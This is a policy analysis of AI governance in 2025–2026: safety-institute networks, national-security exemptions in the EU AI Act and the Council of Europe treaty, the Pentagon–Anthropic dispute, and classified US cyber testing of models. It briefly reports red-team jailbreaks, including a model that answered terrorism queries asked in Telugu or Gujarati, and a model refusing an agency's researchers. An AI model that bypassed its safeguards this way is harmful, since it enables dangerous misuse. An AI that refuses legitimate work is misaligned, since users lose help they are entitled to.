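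In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the United Nations Security Council, according to the Associated Press. They presented AI as a shared security threat, an attempt at macrosecuritisation, but President Trump, whose government has a veto on the council, rejected worldwide regulation that same month. Both men also sell the technology they were warning about, which gives sceptical governments an easy reason to doubt them.

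### What is left of the network's purpose

Some evidence supports the view that the network survives because it is unpolitical. The United States was still a listed member in 2026, under a president who rejects most international regulation. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members met in Seoul that year and completed their first guidance for independent testers. It includes advice on choosing suitable tests, keeping proper records and getting a model to perform as well as it can. The Canadian institute published an argument for disclosing as much as possible about tests while withholding details that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyber-attacks. Few politicians will object to any of this, and the third joint test shows why testers need it.

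But the network's work has become narrower. In San Francisco the members agreed to build a shared scientific basis for assessing the risks of advanced AI. By early 2026 they considered it an open question whether a test should come with a "risk model", an explanation of how what it measures could lead to harm. Some tests don't need one, but without it a government may learn that a model is good at a task and still not know whether that ability is dangerous.

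The members also seem to do less together. They completed three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, and Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no later one. Some work has continued on a smaller scale. The institutes of Singapore and South Korea followed up on the third exercise by testing whether LLM agents leak information during 12 routine office and web tasks (*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, 2026).

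The critics are therefore right that the network has lost part of its purpose, although it never had the powers some of them might want. Its members can improve one another's methods, but they can't make a company or a government hand over a model. In September 2026, the White House asked American companies to keep new models from the British institute, although both countries belonged to the network. In Seoul they had agreed to share information about models "as appropriate", and each government still decided for itself what that meant.

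## National-security exemptions in the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention

The network of safety institutes is voluntary, but European governments have also written binding rules for AI. The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, and that year the Council of Europe, a separate human-rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. Both texts exempt national security, so whether a regulator may examine an AI system at all can depend on whether its use counts as national security.

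### What the AI Act excludes

Article 2(3) of the Act, which Holistic AI's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces as amended in 2026, exempts AI systems to the extent that people sell or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", regardless of who carries out the work. A private contractor is therefore exempt when it builds a system solely for an intelligence agency. Article 2(3) also exempts systems that are not on the EU market but whose output is used in the EU exclusively for those purposes. For example, a company could run such a system abroad and send the results to a European security service.

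"Exclusively" refers to the purpose, so a company that sells the same system to spies and to banks cannot claim that the whole system is exempt. Under Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, the Act applies if someone puts an exempt system to civilian or police use, even temporarily, as Constantino and van der Linden (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*. They think a repurposed military system would probably count as high-risk and have to meet the Act's strictest requirements for permitted systems. But when an agency uses a civilian system for national security, that use falls outside the Act, according to the recital's closing lines (reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 24*).

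The legal basis for the AI Act's national-security exemption is Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union. *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance* quotes the article, under which national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". For military systems, Recital 24 of the Act adds that international law is better suited to regulating lethal force.

### La Quadrature du Net

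The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, does not read the treaty clause as absolute, though it sounds that way. In October 2020 the court ruled on national laws that made telephone and internet companies keep or hand over data about their customers' communications and locations, in cases including one brought by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group. It accepted that governments define their own security interests, but held that the "mere fact" that a measure protects national security "cannot render EU law inapplicable".

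EU law applied because these laws placed duties on private companies. Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, explains that the court left outside EU law only what the state does itself, without involving a private actor. Governments could no longer routinely order companies to keep everyone's records, even for national security, but they could still do so when facing a genuine and serious threat. According to SCL's *General retention of data is permitted only for national security concerns* (2020), such an order may last only as long as strictly necessary, though a government can extend it if the threat continues.

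Vogiatzoglou argues that Article 2(3) conflicts with this ruling because it exempts private companies along with public agencies, and that a future judgment could narrow the exemption. Constantino and van der Linden conclude, more cautiously, that the treaty did not require the EU to exempt national security from the Act. Their conclusion is better supported. In 2020 the court was interpreting a directive that already covered telecommunications companies, so it did not settle whether legislators could exclude security work from a law altogether, as they deliberately did in the AI Act.

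### How governments got the exemption

France's highest administrative court responded to the 2020 judgment by insisting on weighing the new EU standards against France's own understanding of its security needs, as *National Security Concerns as an Exception to EU Standards on Data Protection* describes. Governments also tried to change the legislation. Vogiatzoglou finds nearly the same wording as Article 2(3) in their 2021 position on a proposed ePrivacy Regulation. He cites a statement on that proposal by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, in arguing that the EU court's limits still apply whenever personal data is involved.

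Slovenia proposed a national-security exemption from the AI Act while it was chairing the governments' negotiations. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil-society group, complained that the text did not make clear whether the exemption covered companies that developed military products without a government contract, or whether it extended to peacekeeping (ECNL, 2022). The exemption in the final Act does cover such companies.

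France pushed hardest for the exemption. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) obtained minutes of closed meetings between EU ambassadors for *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*. On 18 November 2022, the French representative said the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later supported France. Someone involved in the negotiations for the European Parliament called the exemption one of the toughest battles and said Parliament had lost it.

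Governments kept the national-security exemption in the EU AI Act and extended it to private contractors. The exemption covers only systems used exclusively for exempt purposes, and civilian uses of those systems fall under the Act. Maggiore and colleagues make the exemption look wider than it is by discussing it together with the Act's separate exceptions for the police, such as the one allowing live facial recognition in investigations of 16 listed crimes. Police who use those exceptions must still meet the Act's conditions.

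### Security and defence in the convention

The Council of Europe convention treats national security and national defence differently. Under Article 3(2), a government "shall not be required to apply" the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, though it may choose to (Council of Europe, 2024). This exemption comes with the understanding that the activities will respect international law, including human rights, and the country's democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the convention entirely, without that condition.

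The negotiators took the wording of the treaty's defence exemption from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps the organisation out of military matters. The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) says that international law still covers defence. It also says that the treaty covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and "dual use" systems when they are used for purposes unrelated to national security. The report is useful guidance but not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

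The convention's security exemption became broader during negotiations. Constantino and van der Linden describe a December 2023 draft that exempted only "essential" national security interests, but the final text omits the word "essential". CINGO, a conference of non-governmental organisations that works with the Council of Europe, had already objected in *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023), pointing to the European Convention on Human Rights as the cornerstone of all the Council's work. That convention does not exclude national security, so Vogiatzoglou argues that excluding it from a newer treaty on AI is hard to justify.

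Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the convention's national-security clause a "blanket exemption". That description is too strong in the case of Europeans, who can still take their governments to the European Court of Human Rights. But the clause's condition that governments follow international law only repeats their existing duties, and the court has no authority over signatories such as the United States.

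Eleven states outside the Council of Europe took part in negotiating the convention, including the United States, Israel and Japan. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* describes national-security exemptions like the convention's as usually necessary to satisfy so many countries.

### One model with two customers

In January 2024 the American think tank CNAS (2024) observed that exempting purely military systems was "easier said than done". This is difficult with general-purpose models because a European company could train one, sell the public a chatbot based on it, and also supply it to the intelligence agency of an EU country that has joined the convention.

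| Use of the model | EU AI Act | Convention |
|---|---|---|
| The public uses the chatbot | Applies | Applies, by whatever means the government has chosen for private companies |
| The agency uses the ordinary chatbot to summarise intercepted messages | Does not apply to this use | The government need not apply it |
| The company builds a special version for the agency alone | Does not apply to that system | The government need not apply it |
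| Police borrow the special version to investigate burglaries | Applies | Applies |
| The army uses the model to plan an operation | Does not apply to this use | Outside the treaty |

The table covers uses and products, but the AI Act also regulates trained models. A model's developer must keep technical documentation and have a policy for complying with copyright law. If the model is among the most capable, the developer must also test it for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Article 2(3) mentions only "AI systems", whereas the Act's exemptions for research mention both systems and models. On a plain reading, the developer therefore still owes all these duties for a model it has released to the public, even if it sells a copy to an intelligence agency. The duties took effect in August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has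 been able to demand information, obtain access to a model or order its recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The Act is harder to apply when an agency uses a specially modified model, such as one that has been trained further on secret files and no longer refuses requests about hacking. The company's safety tests cover the original model, and the Act does not clearly require anyone to test the modified one. The Commission might argue that the company has made a new general-purpose model. The government would probably answer that any inspection would interfere with its powers over national security, which Article 2(3) also protects. The remaining limits might be those in the company's contract, which customers can also resist, as the American military did when it demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's models.

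EU data-protection law could still apply to some of this work. Vogiatzoglou argues that it does if the agency gives the model records that an internet provider collected, because the processing is then no longer purely governmental.

Vogiatzoglou also expects that companies selling to both security agencies and other customers will have to build at least two systems, one that complies with the Act and one that doesn't. But they could sell the compliant system to everyone, and she doubts that separate systems for security agencies would be profitable. If companies sold only the compliant system, agencies would get some of the Act's safeguards as part of the product, though the Act still wouldn't regulate how they used it.

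### The case for exemption

The need for secrecy is the most practical argument for exempting security agencies. A public register of their AI systems, or an inspector's report on one, could show an adversary what the agencies can detect. This risk justifies keeping inspection results secret, but it is a weaker reason for having no inspections, because governments could give outside inspectors security clearance.

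Governments can also argue that they already regulate their own intelligence services. Constantino and van der Linden cite the Netherlands, whose 2017 intelligence law requires accurate data and trustworthy algorithms. They think these rules may be similar to the AI Act's requirements on human oversight and reliability, which would make the Act unnecessary there. But they doubt the argument works for countries with a record of questionable intelligence practices, and an EU-wide exemption covers those countries too.

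The exemptions may also have been necessary to reach any agreement. France would have fought an AI Act that covered its security services, and the United States might not have signed the convention without an exemption. But signatures have not led to ratifications. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian news article, suggests that governments hesitate partly because domestic approval takes time and partly because the treaty would create a conference of member governments to interpret it and monitor compliance. Some governments seem reluctant to accept mild outside oversight even with the security exemption.

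### The case against it

The main objection to the exemptions is that they cover some of the most dangerous uses of AI. Constantino and van der Linden imagine an intelligence tool that searches public information and flags the wrong person, who is then put under surveillance and eventually prosecuted. They also warn that secrecy can prevent such tools from being properly tested for weaknesses that hackers could exploit. The exemptions also limit oversight of the risk of losing control of an AI system. If a European government ran a state AI project like the one Aschenbrenner forecast, and used it only for defence and intelligence, neither the AI Act nor the convention would require an outside body to examine it.

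Anton Ekker, a Dutch lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that he expects the exemptions to make little practical difference because national constitutions still protect people's rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, a Belgian academic, replied in the same article that this protection usually comes only after the harm. Her point matters more for AI safety because testing a model before use is meant to prevent accidents that no court could undo.

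Governments might also relabel ordinary work as national security. The AI Act doesn't define the term. In 2020 the Court of Justice described national security as protection against activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism, and distinguished it from public security, which concerns more general and permanent risks. Vogiatzoglou thinks this is hard to apply, especially for a developer who has to decide which rules will cover a system before selling it. She fears that some governments will stretch the term to cover border control, and cites as a bad precedent the Pegasus scandal, in which European governments invoked national security to justify using spyware.

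These exemptions predate the recent tendency to treat AI safety as national security. Their wording goes back at least to 2021, and the underlying treaty clause is older. But this tendency could make the exemptions matter more, because a government that already describes most advanced AI as a security matter will find it easier to argue that a particular system falls outside the Act, even though the legal test depends on what the system is used for.

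### Use of the exemptions so far

There is no well-known case of a government publicly relying on Article 2(3) to keep a particular AI system outside the Act. Civil-liberties groups accused Hungary of using facial recognition in breach of the Act's prohibitions, but according to Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, Hungary had not invoked national security.

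This reveals little about how often agencies benefit from the exemption, because they don't have to claim it or notify anyone. They have also had few reasons to mention it. The Act's prohibitions became enforceable in August 2025, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found about six months later that no authority had announced any action under them. In 2026, lawmakers agreed to postpone most duties on high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028. The same amendments left the exemption's central wording unchanged.

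The Commission wants the exclusions to be read narrowly. In its February 2025 guidelines, it says that authorities should not let them undermine the Act's protections, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. But the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what Article 2(3) means.

The convention's exemption had no legal effect as of September 2026, because the treaty was not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, and Portfolio reported that only the EU had ratified it. International law already obliges the signatories not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but it would be hard to show that a government had done so by using AI for national security, since the treaty would let it exempt that use.

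## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use

The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of Anthropic's Claude models led to a public dispute in 2026 over the limits in the company's contract terms. Anthropic refused to allow the models to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then declared the company a national security risk.

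### The contract talks

The most detailed public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which relies mostly on facts that neither side disputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret security clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The company had no technical means of enforcing these two limits and couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do.

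In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to put Claude on a new military platform. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

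Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained his reasons for the limits in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended. Better models could resolve his concern about autonomous warfare, but resolving the one about surveillance would also require new laws.

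Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that no supplier would have a veto over his department, and he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats treated Claude as both too dangerous to use and essential.

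Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He made the formal determination on 3 March. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing that they were "very close".

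### What the designation is for

In 2010, Congress created the older of the two powers that Hegseth used, because it feared that enemies could tamper with technology the military bought from a global industry. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national-security computer systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert them. Pentagon instructions from 2012 described the danger as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements.

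Section 3252 lets the secretary exclude a supplier without the hearing that the government normally gives a contractor first. Instead, he must consult officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. Hegseth's announcement barred contractors from all business with Anthropic, which the section doesn't allow.

His other power came from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the Pentagon ordered its staff under this designation to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and told contractors not to use them in Pentagon work.

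In a four-page memo justifying the designation, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that the model might contain back doors, and that the company had become hostile in the press. He treated a domestic supplier's own rules as the threat, whereas the usual claims are about enemy misuse, foreign competition or loss of control.

The memo's technical argument proved weak. A deployed Claude model doesn't change, and Anthropic can't access it. To alter its behaviour, the company has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government later abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after delivery, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

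### Two courts and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first designation on 26 March and ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that Anthropic was not the kind of threat Section 3252 describes, and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for public criticism. Officials had also given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

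Judge Lin did not believe that the Pentagon expected sabotage. Michael's email of 4 March suggested that it did not, as did the government's later talks with Anthropic about Mythos, which the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using in April. Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend the second designation. It contrasted "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial interference in military procurement during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September it upheld the designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse tasks. He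 accepted that the company might have noble intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
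| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful |

The rulings are compatible as readings of two different laws, since the D.C. majority didn't dispute that the older law requires a bad motive. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought FASCSA requires a bad motive too. But the courts also differed on how much the government had to prove. The majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and it resolved ambiguities in the law in his favour because national security was involved, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

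The majority's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Judge Lin also examined what appears to be the same episode, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The two disputed limits were only in Anthropic's contract terms and were not built into the military version, so the two sides had not been arguing about the training that the majority called manipulation.

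The majority had a better argument about future models, because a company that can train one model to refuse a task can train the next to refuse more, although any developer can do this. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings are opaque.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit in October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would let the government punish American companies for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expected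 the full court to take the case because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless Anthropic wins, contractors that use Claude in Pentagon work risk breaching their contracts.

### Who decides on military use

The Pentagon's main argument is that elected governments answer to voters for how they fight, while a company answers mainly to its owners. If every supplier could add its own rules, commanders would have to know which lawful uses each supplier allowed. A commander under missile attack could not wait for a company to approve an exception, yet Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits.

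Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, agreed with Judge Lin that courts should be able to review national-security claims. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over the lawful military uses of a critical AI system.

Michael has described the restrictions more broadly than the court record does. He told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Lin found that the company had agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions. If Michael's description were right, the Pentagon would have a much stronger case for excluding Claude from its contractors' work.

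Anthropic argued that a developer knows best where its product fails. Manufacturers routinely tell customers what their products can't safely do. Amodei wrote that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise in running operations, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The phrase "all lawful uses" also has a weakness, as his surveillance argument shows, because it can cover uses that are lawful only because legislators never considered them.

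Companies and governments are both free to refuse a deal, so the democratic argument is a good reason to end the contract. It also partly supports keeping Claude out of contractors' weapons work, since the Pentagon depends on what they build, but it does not justify cutting off a company's unrelated business.

Anthropic's refusal did not stop the military from getting AI elsewhere. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater". Whether or not he was right, one company's rules can't prevent a dangerous use of AI if its competitors will supply the AI for it.

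*'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank aligned with Trump has also supported the Pentagon by pointing the D.C. Circuit to Anthropic's own warnings about the threat that frontier models pose to the world. But those warnings concern the whole industry, so they are a better reason to test every developer's models than to exclude one developer.

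### Whether arms-race language lowers safety standards

Heidy Khlaaf, who criticised the British institute's partnership with a defence laboratory, and her colleague Sarah Myers West had already warned about military AI in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They argue that AI companies and safety organisations use fear of China and speculation about existential risk to replace established safety standards with weaker ones. They think this also damages national security, because unreliable systems cause military mistakes and commercial models give enemies new ways to attack.

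Their main comparison is with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, developed early methods of risk analysis during the arms race with the Soviet Union. He wanted experts to estimate the danger and democratic institutions to decide how much of it was acceptable. For nuclear power he recommended a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

Once society has chosen a limit, engineers can set targets for particular equipment. One common scale has four safety integrity levels, ranging from the lowest, where a protective system may fail between 1 and 10 per cent of the times it is needed, to the highest, where it may fail no more than once in 10,000 times. The developer then writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a specific job in a specific setting. Testers check that the system meets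 its specification and that it does its job in real conditions.

Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies have borrowed this vocabulary without adopting the discipline behind it. Some promise, for example, that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but they don't define catastrophe or give an acceptable failure rate. Companies also rely on general benchmarks and on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers, but neither shows whether a model can identify a military target. By comparison, aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for its intended use.

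They cite an Israeli military algorithm that used data from mobile-phone towers to estimate how many civilians were near a target. It did not account for phones that were switched off or for children without phones.

The Anthropic dispute gives some support to Khlaaf and Myers West's argument. Hegseth's January memo introduced the "any lawful use" rule under a heading that rejected "utopian idealism". The rule settles what the military may do with a model but sets no standard for how often the model may fail. Their criticism also applies to Anthropic, because Amodei was asking the Pentagon to accept his company's judgement of what was safe. Khlaaf and Myers West want legislatures, courts and civil society to help set the limits.

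Soldiers have strong reasons to want equipment that works, since a faulty system can kill them. The Pentagon tests Claude before approving it for operations, and Anthropic neither performs nor supervises those tests, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Khlaaf and Myers West quote the U.S. Navy's chief information officer, who advised against operational use of commercial models.

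This reply works best for failures that hurt a military's own side. Commanders have less direct reason to worry about foreign civilians or citizens whom a surveillance system wrongly flags. Fear of a rival may also persuade them to accept an unreliable weapon rather than wait for a better one. The two sides in this dispute also meant different things by reliability. The Pentagon feared that Claude would refuse an order, while Anthropic feared that it would obey and make a deadly mistake, which a model could do even if it passed every test for obedience.

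The Pentagon's tests compare Claude's answers with those of people and with earlier results. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a standard for defence systems because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason not to rely on averages alone, but excluding the comparison goes too far, since a commander choosing between an analyst and a model needs to know which makes more mistakes.

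Some of their technical claims are also too strong. They write that neural networks can't solve tasks outside their training data, which is hard to reconcile with the original security research Britain's institute saw OpenAI's models do in 2026.

Khlaaf and Myers West's weakest claim is that arms-race language causes lower safety standards. They show that the two often appear together, but they don't compare military AI programmes that use such language with others that don't. General-purpose models would be hard to certify even without such language, and Khlaaf and Myers West admit that agreeing on acceptable risks can take decades. Their history also shows that an arms race doesn't have to lower standards, because Starr did his work during one. The danger is greater when officials measure security by speed, as they do when they frame AI policy around competitiveness.

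### Outside oversight and foreign governments

The lawsuits subjected the government to outside oversight. They made Michael's memo and months of private emails public, and Judge Lin checked the Pentagon's explanation against its own conduct. The security framing did not prevent either court from reviewing the government's actions. But the D.C. Circuit, which reviewed the second designation, deferred to the government on national security, so the government had less to prove there.

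The two limits in Anthropic's contract were a poor substitute for oversight because the company couldn't check whether the Pentagon obeyed them. Losing them meant losing only a promise. Punishing the company may do more harm than that by discouraging others from speaking. Thirty-eight employees of AI companies told the California court that the punishment would chill professional debate about the technology's risks, and trade associations said their members feared similar treatment.

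The dispute is weak evidence about cooperation between states because it was between an American company and its own government. No foreign government had to accept inspections, share test results or join a common standard. Allies also had little stake in the surveillance limit, which protected only Americans. Foreign companies that work for the Pentagon presumably have to keep Claude out of that work, but this affects cooperation only slightly. The export control that Washington imposed on newer Anthropic models in June 2026 affected allies much more directly.

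## American model testing and the move to classified benchmarks

While the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic over a contract, other American officials were deciding how the government should test every leading company's models. A small civilian institute had done most of this testing and could publish its findings. In June 2026 President Trump gave the key decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks. Much of the system is now hidden from the public, including rules that the companies have seen.

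### From safety institute to standards centre

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the standards agency NIST. Its staff were to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and run a consortium of outside groups, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. In August 2024 the institute announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, MeriTalk reports. These gave it access to major new models before and after release. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements left out other leading developers and made no provision for telling the public about the tests, so disclosure depended on what officials chose to release.

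Security agencies joined the work through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force, which American officials announced in November 2024. The institute convened the task force, so specialists from across government could take part in tests and comment on them while a civilian body stayed in charge.

NIST, the institute's parent agency, was already withholding some results. In October 2024 about 40 researchers spent two days trying to break AI systems for NIST at a conference in Virginia and found 139 new ways around the safeguards. One model from Meta gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Telugu or Gujarati. NIST never published the report. People familiar with it told WIRED that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability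 study under wraps*. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been very difficult under Biden too.

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025. CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role* described the institute's future under Trump as unclear. On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that earlier officials had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation. But most of the tasks he gave CAISI concerned national security, including leading unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks and looking for back doors in foreign models.

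Lutnick also wanted CAISI to help American companies win. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, quotes an instruction "to ensure US dominance of international AI standards". CAISI became industry's main contact in government, whereas the original institute was also supposed to work with universities and civil society. Oduro acknowledges that the focus had begun to narrow before the institute was renamed. While planning the institute in 2023, NIST proposed a working group on society and technology, which then became one on safety and security.

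On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, which let testers see what a model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. The new agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

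Within a week, the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Reuters found an error message in its place, and the department did not immediately explain why (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*).

### Mythos and the hands-off policy

Until that spring the administration had mostly tried to remove rules on AI. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and in December he told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, as the law firm Ropes & Gray recounts. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress adopt a single national standard.

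In April Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find complicated flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the model greatly shortens the time hackers need to prepare an attack. Anthropic said it had found thousands of flaws, although that is the company's own count. Anthropic restricted the model's release through a programme called Project Glasswing.

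If a bank's engineers get such a model weeks before the public does, they can look for flaws in their own systems before criminals can use the model to find them. They need the head start because a software flaw stays dangerous until somebody has written a fix and users have installed it. This gave an administration that disliked regulation a reason to care which customers a company served first.

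*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, says models like Mythos threw the hands-off policy into disarray. Trump's order supports this account, because the test it created covers only the cyber abilities for which Mythos had become known. The change in what AI could do probably explains the policy better than any change in how officials talked about AI.

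Trump turned to an intelligence agency even though CAISI was already testing models for cyber risks. According to the Journal's unnamed sources, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had pushed to give security more weight in these evaluations. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's power. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow companies down.

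The administration's feud with Anthropic may have weakened CAISI as well. In April the White House forced the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of starting, and some officials blamed the feud. The Paris School of security studies would expect such rivalry between agencies.

### How the executive order works

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, begins with competitiveness. It attributes American leadership in AI to the country's talent and to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up a testing system, which is supposed to work like this:

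1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, lead the development of a classified test of models' cyber abilities and choose a threshold. They consult NIST and several White House officials.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building crosses the threshold. The NSA director decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
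3. The developer can give the government access to that model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power and banking.

The order contains no public definition of a covered frontier model beyond this procedure. The test also leaves out much of AI safety. A model that was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold even if it could help someone make a pathogen or deceived its developers. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from safety, in the sense of giving AI human values, to protection from attacks. Trump still addressed safety three days after the order, when he signed a memorandum requiring the AI used by national-security agencies to be "reliable, robust, steerable,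 and controllable". This requirement directly protects only the government, as a customer.

The 30-day window is counted back from a model's release to trusted partners, not its public release. If a company planned to give a model to banks on 1 September and to the public on 1 November, officials could have it from 2 August. If they kept their access, they would have about three months before the public release. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to a Politico report that SiliconANGLE cites. The reduction may therefore matter less than it seems, at least for models that go to trusted partners well before the public.

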